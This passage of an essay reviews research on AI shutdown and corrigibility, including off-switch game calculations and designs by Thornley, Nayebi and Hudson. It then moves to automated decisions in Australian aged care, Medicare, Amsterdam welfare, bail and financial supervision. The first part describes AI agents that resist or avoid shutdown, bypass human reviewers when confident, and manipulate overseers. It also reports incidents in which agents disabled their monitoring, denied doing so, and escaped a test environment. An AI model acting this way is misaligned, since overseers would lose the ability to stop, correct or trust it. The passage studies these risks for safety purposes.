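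Simple rewards and penalties tend to replace one kind of bad behaviour with another. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) gives the example of an agent on a grid that has to reach a target and must cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request. A button elsewhere on the grid disables these requests. Without added incentives, the agent goes straight to the target and refuses any request. If the designers penalise refusals, it first detours to press the button. If they instead reward it for accepting requests, it loops back to trigger more of them. They could also penalise pressing the button, but a real agent may have more ways to prevent a request than anyone can list.

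Thornley describes the difficulty as a knife edge. Suppose an agent values a short run and a long run equally, so it has no reason to resist or seek shutdown. Under fairly mild assumptions about its preferences, adding one point to the long run gives it a reason to avoid shutdown, and adding one point to the short run gives it a reason to seek shutdown. Designers can hardly keep the two exactly balanced as the agent's circumstances change.

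### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model an agent that tries to benefit a human but is unsure what the human wants. The agent can act without oversight, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the agent off.

Suppose the agent believes that an action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, and switching off is worth 0. If the agent defers to a human who knows the action's true value, the human will allow the action if it is good and switch the agent off if it is bad, so deferring has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7. Leaving the off switch working therefore raises the expected value by 6, even though the agent thinks the action is probably good.

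People make mistakes, however. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *q*, deferring is worth:

0.7 × 10 × (1 − *q*) − 0.3 × 20 × *q* = 7 − 13*q*

This exceeds the value of acting at once as long as *q* is below 6/13, or about 0.46. The calculation is a special case of a formula in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017), which works for any belief about the action and any rate of human error. The table applies it to agents that are more confident in the same action.

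| Agent's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring | Highest human error rate at which deferring is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 − 13*q* | 46% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 − 11*q* | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1*q* | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 − 10*q* | 0% |

If an agent is certain that an action is good and there is any chance of human error, it does better to bypass the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think bypassing the human is sometimes right. For example, they think a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch.

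The threshold is the same as in the override formula for deciding whether human review reduces harm. With a 30% error rate, and bad actions doing twice as much harm as good actions do good, reviewers must be more than 7/6 times as likely to block a bad action as a good one, which again gives 46%. An agent that bypasses a poor reviewer may therefore be doing what a well-informed organisation would choose. But here the agent itself estimates its own reliability and the human's, and the override is meant to protect people when those estimates are wrong.

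### When the incentive to defer fails

If the agent starts with the wrong beliefs, its incentive to defer can disappear when people most need it. Suppose it is 99% sure that an action is good, when such actions are good only 70% of the time, and the human errs in 10% of cases. The agent will act without deferring, because it calculates that deferring is worthwhile only if the human errs no more than about 2% of the time. The true expected value of acting is 1, compared with 5.7 for deferring. An agent that has learned a misspecified proxy may be just as confident while pursuing the wrong goal.

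The kind of error a human reviewer makes also matters. If the reviewer approves everything, deferring is worth 1, the same as acting, so the agent gains nothing by keeping or removing the override. If the reviewer blocks everything, deferring is worth 0, so the agent gains 1 by bypassing them. Wängberg and colleagues note that people can choose badly because their preferences are inconsistent or because they can't process the data fast enough.

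The agent may also be able to get the human's information elsewhere. In the game, deferring is valuable only because the human's choice reveals whether the action is good. If the agent could predict that choice from old emails with a 5% error rate, using the prediction would be worth 6.35, while asking a human who errs 10% of the time would be worth 5.7. Improving an agent's understanding of what people want is usually desirable, but it can therefore weaken the agent's reason to wait for them.

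*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber et al., 2024) found that when the human and the AI each know something the other doesn't, giving either one more information can make the AI defer more or less. Giving reviewers better evidence is still worthwhile because it improves their decisions, but it may not make a planning agent consult them more.

Hudson's objection is more basic. The result holds only if the agent is already trying to do what is good for the human, and nobody has a reliable way to build such an agent. The agent that earns points for closing claims, for example, would gain nothing from learning that its supervisor wanted it to stop.

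### Designs that do not depend on uncertainty

Other designs try to make an agent accept being stopped whatever its goal. Wängberg and colleagues list earlier ideas, including making the agent indifferent to human interference, keeping it from learning that an off switch exists, and making it prefer shutdown. Preferring shutdown limits the harm an agent can do, but the agent is of little use if it can easily get itself switched off.

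Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent might prefer making 100 paperclips to making 99 before a given shutdown time, but would choose at random between an early and a late shutdown. Making the later run better would not change that, so the approach does not depend on balancing the values of the two runs exactly. Thornley compares this to someone who has no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still has none when chocolate chips are added to the mint, even though they like mint better with the chips.

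A paperclip-making agent might face a 50% chance of early shutdown. It will make ten paperclips in a short run or 100 in a long one, an average of 55. By giving up one paperclip, it can cut the chance of early shutdown to 10%. It will then make nine or 99, and its average rises to 90. An ordinary agent that maximises its average output would make that trade. Thornley's agent ignores how likely each run length is and compares runs of equal length. Since ten is better than nine and 100 is better than 99, it does not interfere with the shutdown button.

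Thornley and co-authors trained simple agents to be neutral about how long they run by giving them less reward for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length. But such an agent may pass up a longer run in which it could do much more good. Thorstad illustrates this with a grid game in which agents can extend their run to collect more coins. If a short run yields one coin and a long one yields 100, a fully neutral agent chooses each half the time and averages 50.5 coins instead of 100. Hudson also objects that the agent treats even a tiny chance of continuing after a shutdown command as guaranteed, so the method does not ensure that the agent can be corrected.

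Nayebi instead gives the agent five separate goals, which are, in order of priority, waiting for human decisions, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. Their weights are far enough apart that success at the task can't compensate for bypassing a human. In the off-switch example, an agent certain that its action is good would gain one point by bypassing a human who is wrong 10% of the time. A penalty of 11 points would outweigh that gain and any larger gain from an action worth at most ten points.

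A finite penalty for disobeying a shutdown command is sure to outweigh the task reward only if that reward has an upper limit. For this reason, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* for a utility scale on which obeying the command takes absolute priority.

Nayebi proves that if the agent learns these goals with small errors, its chance of violating them stays below a limit that depends on the size of the errors. But an agent that always waits for people can still do harm if they approve a harmful action. Nayebi's proof that the design benefits people assumes a vigilant human who switches the agent off whenever its action would be worse than stopping. The design also requires more human review, which is already scarce. And if an attacker can modify the agent, no general procedure can determine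 whether the modified version will ever break the rules, although it is possible to check a limited number of steps.

Hudson's approach keeps the agent's original goal but changes how the agent scores its actions. In the grid example, suppose the direct route is worth 10 points if the agent refuses shutdown requests and 5 if it accepts them, while the detour to the button is worth 9 either way. Hudson first lets the agent refuse requests without penalty, which makes the detour pointless. The new scoring then values each route as if the agent had refused, giving the direct route 10 and the detour 9, and adds a small bonus, say 0.1, for accepting. The agent scores highest, at 10.1, by taking the direct route and accepting any request.

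Hudson proves that for a wide class of goals, the changed agent performs as well as the original until someone asks for an update. The agent also behaved as intended in grid experiments, and a version of the approach written into the prompt made language models much less likely to hide their reasoning to avoid shutdown. The approach's two practical weaknesses are that the score depends on a prediction of what would happen if the agent refused, and that the agent has no incentive to avoid blocking updates if it loses nothing by blocking them.

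For consequential decisions, Nayebi's ranking most closely matches what an organisation wants, because an agent that waits for people is useful whenever a mistake would be hard to undo. Hudson's method places fewer requirements on the original goal. The evidence for both is mainly proofs and small experiments, and nobody has shown that training can reliably give a large, general-purpose agent either design.

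### How serious is the problem?

Thorstad, a philosopher, questions whether the problem of AI resisting shutdown supports fears that AI could destroy humanity's future. The usual argument is that an agent will resist shutdown because survival helps with almost any goal. But an agent can have several goals, including respect for what people want, and a catastrophe would frustrate many of them. Predicting that an agent would resist shutdown while causing a catastrophe requires further assumptions about its goals and how it weighs them.

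Thorstad also objects to applying Thornley's earlier theorem to an agent that someone has asked to stop, because a request can change the agent's choice. A dog that would rather keep something disgusting in its mouth may still drop it when its owner says so. An agent might stop because it cares about respecting requests, or because an urgent warning is evidence that carrying on would end badly. The second reason applies only if the agent regards the human as a useful source of information, which the off-switch game also assumes.

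Another formal argument assumes that an agent is equally likely to learn any goal consistent with its training. Under that assumption, most possible goals favour avoiding shutdown in some new situations. Thorstad replies that trained systems generalise from similar cases. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one just because its training included no albino snakes. This is a good reply, but it doesn't show how well a particular model has learned to honour stop requests.

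Thorstad's standard is also higher than a benefits agency or hospital needs. There, a system's refusal to stop can matter without threatening humanity. An agent that keeps sending wrong decisions for an hour after staff tell it to stop can do serious damage, even if it would readily stop when it detected a coming catastrophe.

*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) makes the contrary case that a human override reduces what any sufficiently capable agent with a settled goal can expect to achieve. By settled, Clark means that the agent expects an override to correct neither its understanding of the goal nor its mistakes in pursuing it. Suppose a task is worth 100 points, people have a 5% chance of intervening, and an intervention loses the agent 80 points on average. The possibility of a veto then lowers its expected score by four points. If the agent could halve the chance of intervention by giving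 up one point, it would come out one point ahead.

An AI system can have an incentive to avoid being overridden even when its goal is human welfare. Destroying humanity would defeat that goal, but the system may gain by influencing the few people who can override it until they no longer do so. If welfare is a sum over millions of people, the harm to a hundred manipulated overseers barely affects the total. The argument fails if the goal counts the loss of accountable oversight as a harm to everyone, or treats people's autonomy as something the system must never violate.

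Poland's employment advisers rarely overrode the software, even though it did nothing to manipulate them. A persuasive agent could deliberately discourage people from overriding it, and the low override rate would then make it look reliable.

Clark's conclusion has limits. The incentive is weak if people rarely intervene, and the agent may lose more by influencing them than it gains. An agent has a reason to keep its overseers if it expects them to catch its errors, even when it is certain of its goal. The argument also doesn't apply to Thornley's agents, because their preferences are incomplete.

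Clark and Thorstad reach different conclusions, but both allow that an agent has reason to stop if it treats an objection as useful evidence. Training may not produce such agents. A model trained to satisfy a grader might ignore a supervisor's objection unless the grader rewarded heeding it.

Current models usually stop when asked, but *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) found that none of the seven models it tested complied in every scenario. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one later denied it. OpenAI did not consider the incidents its most severe, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

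### A stop that does not need the system's cooperation

These findings mean that an agent's willingness to stop is a poor safeguard on its own, though they do not show that dangerous resistance is common. Even if only 1% of agents ignored a stop request, an organisation that told 1,000 agents to stop would still have about ten running.

Perez (2026) argues in *The Law of Stop* that stopping an AI agent should depend on controls the agent can't alter, disable or get around. Ordinary software carries out a language model's requests, so an operator can halt the model's actions by revoking that software's password, closing its account or cutting its connection.

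External controls have to cover every route the agent can use to act. If it has copies on other servers or has started tasks through another company's service, closing one account may leave some of them running. The people operating the controls also need trustworthy evidence that something is wrong, which they may not have if the agent can change its own records. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion before learning its source, so stopping it did not depend on the agents or on OpenAI.

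An AI system also has to obey stop requests only from authorised people. Biyani and colleagues found that when models could not verify a stop request, those most likely to obey genuine requests also tended to obey false ones. A false stop could interrupt benefit payments or prescriptions, so an organisation needs to authenticate stop requests and have a fallback ready.

The law so far does little to govern how AI systems are stopped. Perez examined 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam and found that only seven contained binding requirements on stopping. The EU's AI Act requires a means of stopping high-risk systems but does not specify who may order a stop or what evidence justifies one.

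Perez also used two language models to classify some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents kept for analysis, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible in principle, cases of informational, economic and social harm mostly lacked the legal authority for it, while cases involving physical harm or AI agents mostly lacked the technical means. The 80% figure probably overstates how often stops fail, since a stop that prevents harm may never appear in a database of harmful incidents. But the difference between the two groups suggests that a law requiring a stop button would leave many cases unsolved.

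Perez's proposal has two layers. The first would require organisations to maintain the means to stop an agent at every possible point, including its accounts, tools and connections. Public authorities would gain emergency power to order a stop at the infrastructure level, such as the computing services the agent runs on, and supervisors and independent evaluators would have an enforceable right to the evidence they need. The second layer would provide backup channels for halting the system, and measures to contain and repair the harm, in case a stop comes too late or reaches only part of the system.

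## Can decisions on benefits, health care and justice meet the conditions?

The law can prevent people from overriding software, even software that would never resist correction. Since November 2025, an algorithm, the Integrated Assessment Tool, has set the level of home-care funding for older Australians, and the assessors who interview them may not change its result. Open Forum's *How computers decide who gets care* reports that the health department insists the tool is not AI because it applies set rules instead of machine learning. The distinction matters little to the people assessed, since the tool makes a decision that people used to make. But a fixed formula does remove the worry that the tool will search for ways to raise its own score.

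### How a case passes through the tool

1. After a referral, an official called a triage delegate contacts the older person, normally within three days, and decides whether they qualify for an assessment. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Aged Care Assessment Manual* (2026) tells delegates to reach their own decision even when an earlier screening has flagged someone as probably ineligible.
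2. An assessor interviews the person and enters the answers. The tool includes 11 clinically validated instruments, covering matters such as mobility, memory and depression, which the assessor uses as needed.
3. The algorithm works through three layers. It considers what the person can do, then how well their needs are already met, and then "compounding factors" that make their case more complex than others with similar abilities and support.
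4. It assigns the person to one of eight levels of the Support at Home programme, to a separate programme of more basic help, or to neither. The eight levels carried yearly budgets from $10,731 to $78,106 in November 2025, according to Mable's *What do Support at Home classifications mean?* A second algorithm sets the person's priority in the queue.
5. An assessment delegate issues the formal decision and must adopt the algorithm's level.
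6. The person has 28 days to ask the department to reconsider.

People therefore decide whether someone gets an assessment at all, but not how much home care follows from it.

### Why assessors lost the override

*Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, by Liao, reports that early guidance promised assessors an override. Officials restricted it just before the new system began, according to internal papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom-of-information law. Assessors could still override the tool to recommend residential care or certain short-term services, such as end-of-life care, but they could not move someone from level 3 to level 4. The override function stayed in the software, and the department planned to monitor its use and raise any misuse with the assessors' employers.

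The department's legal reason was that section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025 prescribes the criteria for each level, so no official may approve a different level. A manual therefore could not grant that power, though the government could have written the rules differently.

Its policy argument is stronger. People with similar needs should get the same funding whoever interviews them, and the money is limited. Moving one person from level 3 to level 4 costs $7,731 a year. If assessors did this for 10,000 people, the extra $77 million would fund about 3,500 others at level 3. An assessor sees the difficulties of the person being interviewed but not those of the people still waiting. About 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025, according to the Australian National Audit Office's page *Aged care single assessment system*.

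But a fixed formula guarantees only that the same answers produce the same level. Two assessors can still rate the same person's mobility differently. Without an override, an assessor who is convinced that level 3 is too low also has a reason to record the person's mobility as slightly worse than it is. An override would leave a written reason that the department could study, whereas an exaggerated answer looks like any other. If the department later uses those answers to refine the algorithm, it will be relying on distorted data.

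### A large trial of something else

The department defends the tool by citing more than 22,000 assessments from a three-month trial in 2023. The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed those data for the department. In its report, which is among the released papers, it mainly considered whether the data were good enough to build a system that would run alongside human funding decisions. It did not examine whether the system would work well enough to make those decisions without a human. It also advised running such a system for a period without affecting funding, which would have been a silent trial.

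The total number of assessments overstates the evidence about less common problems. Fewer than 3% of the trial assessments used the scales for incontinence or for depression, so each scale had at most about 660 results. Taylor Fry thought most participants had not met the criteria for using these scales. That explanation is reasonable, but there is still little data on the people who do meet them.

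Liao reports that officials acknowledged at a Senate hearing that nobody had trialled the algorithm before its introduction. In October 2026 the department also said that more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 had informed changes to the algorithm. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

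Aged Care Insite also notes that each of the 11 instruments has its own error rate and that the errors compound. If each instrument were right 95% of the time and the errors were independent, three instruments would all be right in 86% of cases, and all 11 in only 57%. A typical assessment would do better than 57%, because assessors use only the instruments a case requires and a small error may not change the level. More seriously, the article says no study has established how well the assessments predict the services people go on to use or how they fare. Without one, nobody can say whether level 3 was enough for the people who got it.

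### What the review requests can and cannot prove

People made 989 requests for review between November 2025 and mid-2026, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25. If the count runs to early June, that is about 140 a month, ten times the earlier rate. By then the department had finalised 606 requests. It affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132. Applicants withdrew 215 requests, and 102 had no legal standing, which leaves 65 unaccounted for.

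Of the 224 decisions that the department affirmed or changed, it changed 132 (59%). This is a poor estimate of how often the tool is wrong, because people who ask for a review are more likely than others to have a bad result. If the tool handled assessments at the 2024–25 pace, it assessed about 117,000 people in those seven months, and the 132 changes are roughly 0.1% of that total. This is also a poor estimate, because many people with a wrong level never ask for a review, and some requests were still pending.

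US health insurance gives an idea of how large the gap can be. KFF, a health research organisation, reported in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 50 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2023* (2025) that these private insurers overturned 81.7% of appealed refusals, but that people appealed only 11.7% of refusals. The health department's inspector general had earlier sampled refusals from 2019, whether or not anyone had appealed, and found that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. The years and standards differ, but a random sample measures errors better than appeals do, and Australia could draw one too.

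Some of the worst complaints concern waiting times. HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026) describes a 91-year-old man in Melbourne who died during the ten-month wait that the algorithm had classed as acceptable. In June 2026 the government announced a priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, whose condition can deteriorate faster than the tool had allowed for. The pathway covers only that diagnosis, whereas an assessor with the power to override the algorithm could have acted on any rapid decline, whatever its cause.

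### The Ombudsman's report

In a report on 26 October 2026, the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the report said the tool was a "technological black box" unless the department made it more transparent. A year earlier, an official had written in an internal email that it was not a black box and that independent experts could examine it. The official also noted that the published rules specify the first two layers of the calculation but omit the regression equations behind the third. The department published information about the algorithm on 6 October 2026, but the Ombudsman said it was not yet clear whether outsiders could use it to reproduce a result.

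The Ombudsman's findings are about how the department ran and explained the system. The Ombudsman did not test whether the results were clinically correct or how often people got a wrong one. The findings are still serious because the department had not complied with two recommendations from the royal commission on Robodebt, an earlier scheme that sent people welfare debt notices without a human looking at individual cases. One was for plain-language explanations, a route to review and public access to the algorithms, and the other was for a body to audit automated decisions.

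The Ombudsman recommended a law allowing assessment delegates to substitute their own decision when the result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. A bill from Senator Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokesperson, would let qualified assessors vary the algorithm's output and give anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 a right to reassessment if they believe the algorithm's result was wrong. The department only noted the Ombudsman's recommendation and pointed to its escalation process for complex cases, in which assessors can change the inputs but the algorithm still sets the funding. The government expects a review process for exceptional circumstances to begin in January 2027, and an independent review of the algorithms should report in the first half of that year.

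The tool has no human override, and it falls short of the other two conditions. Its domain is bounded only in the sense that the form has a fixed set of questions and a short list of outcomes. Two people with identical answers may differ in ways the questions don't cover, such as having a daughter who is about to move abroad. People also disagree about how to measure need, because a family may care most about safety, the older person about staying independent, and the government about spreading a budget fairly.

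Restoring the override would take unusually little work. Most reviewers have to study a file from scratch, but the assessor has already met the person and, like the child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, knows things that the score leaves out. It is unclear whether overrides would improve decisions, because assessors may lean towards generosity. The department could find out by asking assessors to record, before they see the algorithm's answer, the level they would choose.

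### Medicare's pilot of AI-assisted authorisation

A US pilot leaves refusals to humans but gives the companies that run it a financial reason to refuse. The WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) model began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and is due to run for six years. It applies to traditional Medicare, the federal health insurance for older and some disabled people, which had rarely required approval before treatment. Technology companies use AI to check requests for certain services that the government considers prone to waste, such as skin substitutes and knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis. Only a licensed clinician may refuse a request, and doctors may resubmit refused requests as often as they like.

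The pilot has a clearer boundary than the Australian tool because it covers named services with written coverage rules, but its objective is more troubling. The companies earn a share of the spending they avert, adjusted for their performance on quality measures. If that share were 10%, refusing a $15,000 implant would earn the company $1,500 whether or not the patient needed it. A wrong refusal loses the company money only if someone challenges it or the quality measures detect it. Savings are the proxy here, and they depart from medical need in a predictable direction, as predicted cost did in the health algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs.

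The clinician who reviews refusals works within the same incentives. Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong reported for ProPublica in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account, and its system is not the one Medicare is using. But the case shows that requiring a doctor's decision has little value without a minimum review time or a check on quality. In a better test of WISeR, independent clinicians would re-examine a random sample of refusals, and Medicare would deduct more from the company's pay for each wrong refusal than that refusal had saved.

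### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam had no such incentive and took unusual care in building Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications to investigate for errors or fraud. Eileen Guo, Gabriel Geiger and Justin-Casimir Braun reported on it in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 characteristics, such as a person's assets and previous benefits, but not nationality or gender. Officials could inspect how each characteristic affected the score.

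The first version nevertheless flagged too many innocent migrants. The developers gave different weights to the past cases in training, and the disparity largely disappeared in their tests. In 2023 the city tried the model on about 1,600 real applications over three months. It now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often than others. It also did not clearly outperform caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate, and the city abandoned it.

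The reversal shows how fragile a fairness correction can be. The model had learned from people whom officials had chosen to investigate, and they differed from the new applicants. Some of the change may also have been chance, because a few months of data contain few wrong flags in each group. But that is a weak defense of the model, because the city can't promise it has removed a bias that it can't measure precisely.

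The objective was also in dispute. The Participation Council, an advisory body that includes benefit recipients, opposed the project outright. A more accurate model would not have resolved its members' objection to treating applicants as suspects. Amsterdam's best decision was to run a pilot with a real possibility of stopping. Australia, by contrast, made its tool compulsory and planned the independent review for later.

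### Can an algorithm outdo judges?

The strongest evidence for automation comes from bail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues trained an algorithm on a large set of New York City arrests from 2008 to 2013. It predicted whether defendants would miss a court date if released, the only risk judges were supposed to consider under New York law. In a simulation, using the algorithm could reduce missed court dates by up to 24.7% with the same number of people detained, or reduce the number detained by up to 41.9% with no increase in missed dates.

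Nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if released, so Kleinberg and colleagues began with a comparison that uses only released defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a stricter judge releases 80 of a similar 100. The algorithm ranks the lenient judge's 90 by risk and detains the ten riskiest. The lenient judge released the other 80, so their behaviour is on record, and researchers can compare it with that of the 80 the stricter judge released. The algorithm's 80 missed fewer court dates. The comparison works because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random.

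The headline figures assume that the algorithm would release some people whom judges had detained. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated how these people would have behaved by looking at similar defendants whom judges had released. This estimate would be too favourable if the judges had noticed signs of risk that were missing from the data. The gains shrank but did not vanish when the researchers assumed that detained people were riskier than the data suggested.

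The judges also made large mistakes. They released nearly half of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released then missed court. If the judges had released these defendants because they knew something reassuring about them, fewer should have missed court. The algorithm still achieved most of the gain when the researchers required it not to worsen racial disparities in detention, so the gain did not come mainly from worsening those disparities.

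One objection is that the algorithm predicts missed court dates, which can result from fleeing the state but also from forgetting the day or failing to find childcare. In *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court* (2020), Alissa Fishbane, Aurélie Ouss and Anuj Shah found that in New York, a redesigned summons form reduced missed dates by 13%, and text-message reminders by 21%. Their subjects faced only low-level charges, so the figures may not apply to everyone at a bail hearing. Even so, the court could reduce part of the risk that the algorithm attributes to the defendant, at far less cost than jail.

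Another objection is that a simulation assumes courts will follow the algorithm's recommendations. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson studied more than a million criminal cases from Kentucky, where a 2011 law required judges to consider a risk score. Releases rose only slightly, and the effect faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also increased. Kentucky used a simpler score and left the decision to judges, so this result does not refute the claim that an algorithm could choose better, but nobody should expect the simulated gain from giving judges advice.

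A court would have to let the algorithm decide to get the full gain. The evidence for its ranking of defendants is good enough that judges who depart from it should have to explain why. But the ranking does not determine how much risk justifies detention. A legislature could set that level openly and let a judge hear reasons for an exception.

### Which parts can software decide?

Each of these decisions contains steps that differ greatly in how well they meet the conditions.

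| Part of the decision | Why software may be suitable | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, such as computing a payment from income | The rule is fixed and anyone can redo the sum | Someone may have entered the wrong income |
| Completeness checks | A missing document is easy to detect | Some people cannot obtain the document |
| Clear approvals | The case meets every published criterion | Fraud, or treatment the patient does not need |
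| Measuring need | Standard questions make answers comparable | People disagree about need, and no later outcome confirms the level |
| Predicting behaviour | Past cases provide outcomes to learn from | The outcomes of people refused or detained are missing |
| Refusing, cutting or detaining | A few rules leave no room for judgement | Unforeseen exceptions and severe harm |

Even an age requirement can take more than arithmetic to check. Most Australians must be 65 to qualify for aged care, but Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people qualify from 50, and need no proof of their identity beyond their own word. Homeless people can also qualify from 50 if they have "prematurely aged", which a date of birth cannot establish. People whose applications were already in progress when the law changed may be a further exception, and the manual tells triage delegates to look for them. Software can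 safely confirm that an applicant is 70, but if the applicant is 58, it should pass the case to a person.

Software that correctly applies benefit rules can start making unlawful decisions when those rules change. In 2022 Australia's Parliament required officials to consider job seekers' individual circumstances before cancelling their benefits. IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands* reports that the agencies did not update their software, which kept cancelling payments automatically until July 2024. An accuracy test against the old rules would not have found a fault. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman uncovers adverse and systematic impacts of automation in TCF* (2025) urged all agencies to keep automated decisions consistent with the law and test them continually.

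### Automating approvals but not refusals

A popular compromise lets software approve a claim but allows only a person to refuse one. WISeR and Utah's prescription pilot both have versions of it. It appeals because someone wrongly refused can lose their home or health, while a wrong approval usually costs the agency money.

Suppose an office receives 10,000 claims, of which 8,000 are valid. The software approves 7,000, and 2% of those approvals are wrong, so the office pays 140 invalid claims. The 3,000 cases that go to caseworkers include 1,140 valid ones. If caseworkers used to spend 20 minutes on each claim, they now have about 67 minutes for each remaining case. They could telephone the applicant, look for missing records and consider circumstances that the form didn't cover.

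Caseworkers may mistake the software's failure to approve a claim for advice to refuse it. Before automation, they might have wrongly refused 3% of the 8,000 valid claims, or 240 people. If they now refuse 20% of the valid claims that reach them, they wrongly refuse 228 people, nearly all with unusual cases. If the extra time lets them cut that rate to 10%, the number falls to 114. Much therefore depends on whether the office gives caseworkers that extra time or cuts staff instead. Mixing in some randomly chosen claims that the software would have approved, without marking them, would stop caseworkers from assuming that every claim they see is suspect.

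Delay can also have the same effect as refusal. An agency that never lets software refuse an application can still tighten the software's standard for approval and leave the other applicants waiting. People with foreign documents or irregular income would wait longest. The agency should therefore set a deadline for deciding the remaining cases and publish waiting times for different groups. If an urgent case is still undecided at the deadline, the agency can make a provisional payment.

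Approvals can cause harm in some fields. Wrongly approving surgery exposes the patient to its risks, and wrongly releasing a defendant can harm someone who had no part in the decision. A welfare agency that discovers an overpayment may demand the money back from a family that has already spent it. The agency could prevent much of that harm by writing off overpayments caused by its own software's mistakes, except in cases of fraud.

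The compromise also assumes that approving and refusing are separate acts, but under the Integrated Assessment Tool, awarding someone level 3 also means refusing them level 4. The compromise could be adapted to fit the tool by treating the algorithm's level as a minimum. The department would start paying at that level without waiting for a review, and an assessor who thought it too low could ask a second assessor to approve a higher one. A capped reserve for these increases would address the government's concern about cost. How often assessors drew on it would also show where they thought the formula fell short.

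## Can economic decisions meet the conditions?

Economic decisions range from blocking a suspicious card payment, which software often does alone, to rescuing a bank, which ministers and central bankers decide. Financial supervision covers both extremes and much in between, so it is a useful case for working out where automation should stop.

### Six questions about financial supervision

The economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann ask six questions about any task that a financial authority might give to AI:

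1. Is there enough data to learn from?
2. Do the rules stay fixed, or does the authority change them in response to events?
3. Are the objectives clear?
4. Can one official decide alone, or do several institutions have to agree?
5. Can people tell who is responsible for any damage?
6. Would a mistake be small, manageable or catastrophic?

The table gives their answers for three tasks.

| Question | Fraud detection | Routine bank supervision | Global financial crisis |
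|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Ample | Ample | Very rare or unavailable |
| Changes to the rules | Very few | Very few | Anything may change |
| Objectives | Clear | Mostly clear | Complex and conflicting |
| Who decides | One authority | One authority | Several, in several countries |
| Responsibility | Mostly clear | Clear | Unclear even afterwards |
| Cost of a mistake | Small | Moderate | Very severe |

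Fraud detection suits software mainly because both kinds of error come to light quickly. Customers complain when a bank blocks a genuine payment or lets a thief empty their account. But mistakes are minor only for the authority, since a family with a frozen account may miss its rent. Fraudsters also change their methods, so last year's data may not fit this year's frauds even if the rules stay the same.

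In routine supervision, officials check whether each bank follows a written rulebook. AI could compare reports with the rules, advise banks and eventually make some rulings. The main difficulty is that banks have a strong incentive to exploit any system that checks them. In *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) warn that a bank could use AI to find forms of borrowing that the legal limits undercount, perhaps through derivatives. Its reports would then pass the supervisor's automated checks while its risk grew.

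Crisis resolution fails on all six questions. In the early 1990s Sweden moved its failed banks' bad loans into separate companies, and in 2023 the Swiss government used emergency powers to let UBS take over Credit Suisse without a shareholder vote. Neither solution was available under existing rules. Politicians take charge in such cases because someone has to change the law or decide whether taxpayers, shareholders or creditors bear the losses.

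The failure of a small bank is an intermediate case. Data are limited, but the objective is clear and the damage is moderate, so software could prepare the plan for an official to approve. People also handle large crises poorly, for much the same reasons as AI. Better advice would be most valuable in large crises, but that is also where it is hardest to test.

### Why the economy is hard to bound

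Unlike the air an autopilot flies through, banks and households change their behaviour when a central bank adopts a new policy. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that patterns in past data are therefore a poor guide to the effects of a new policy. His argument, now called the Lucas critique, is closely related to Goodhart's law.

Suppose unemployment, *u*, depends on inflation, *π*, and on the inflation that people expected when they agreed their wages, *π*ᵉ:

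*u* = 5 − 0.5(*π* − *π*ᵉ)

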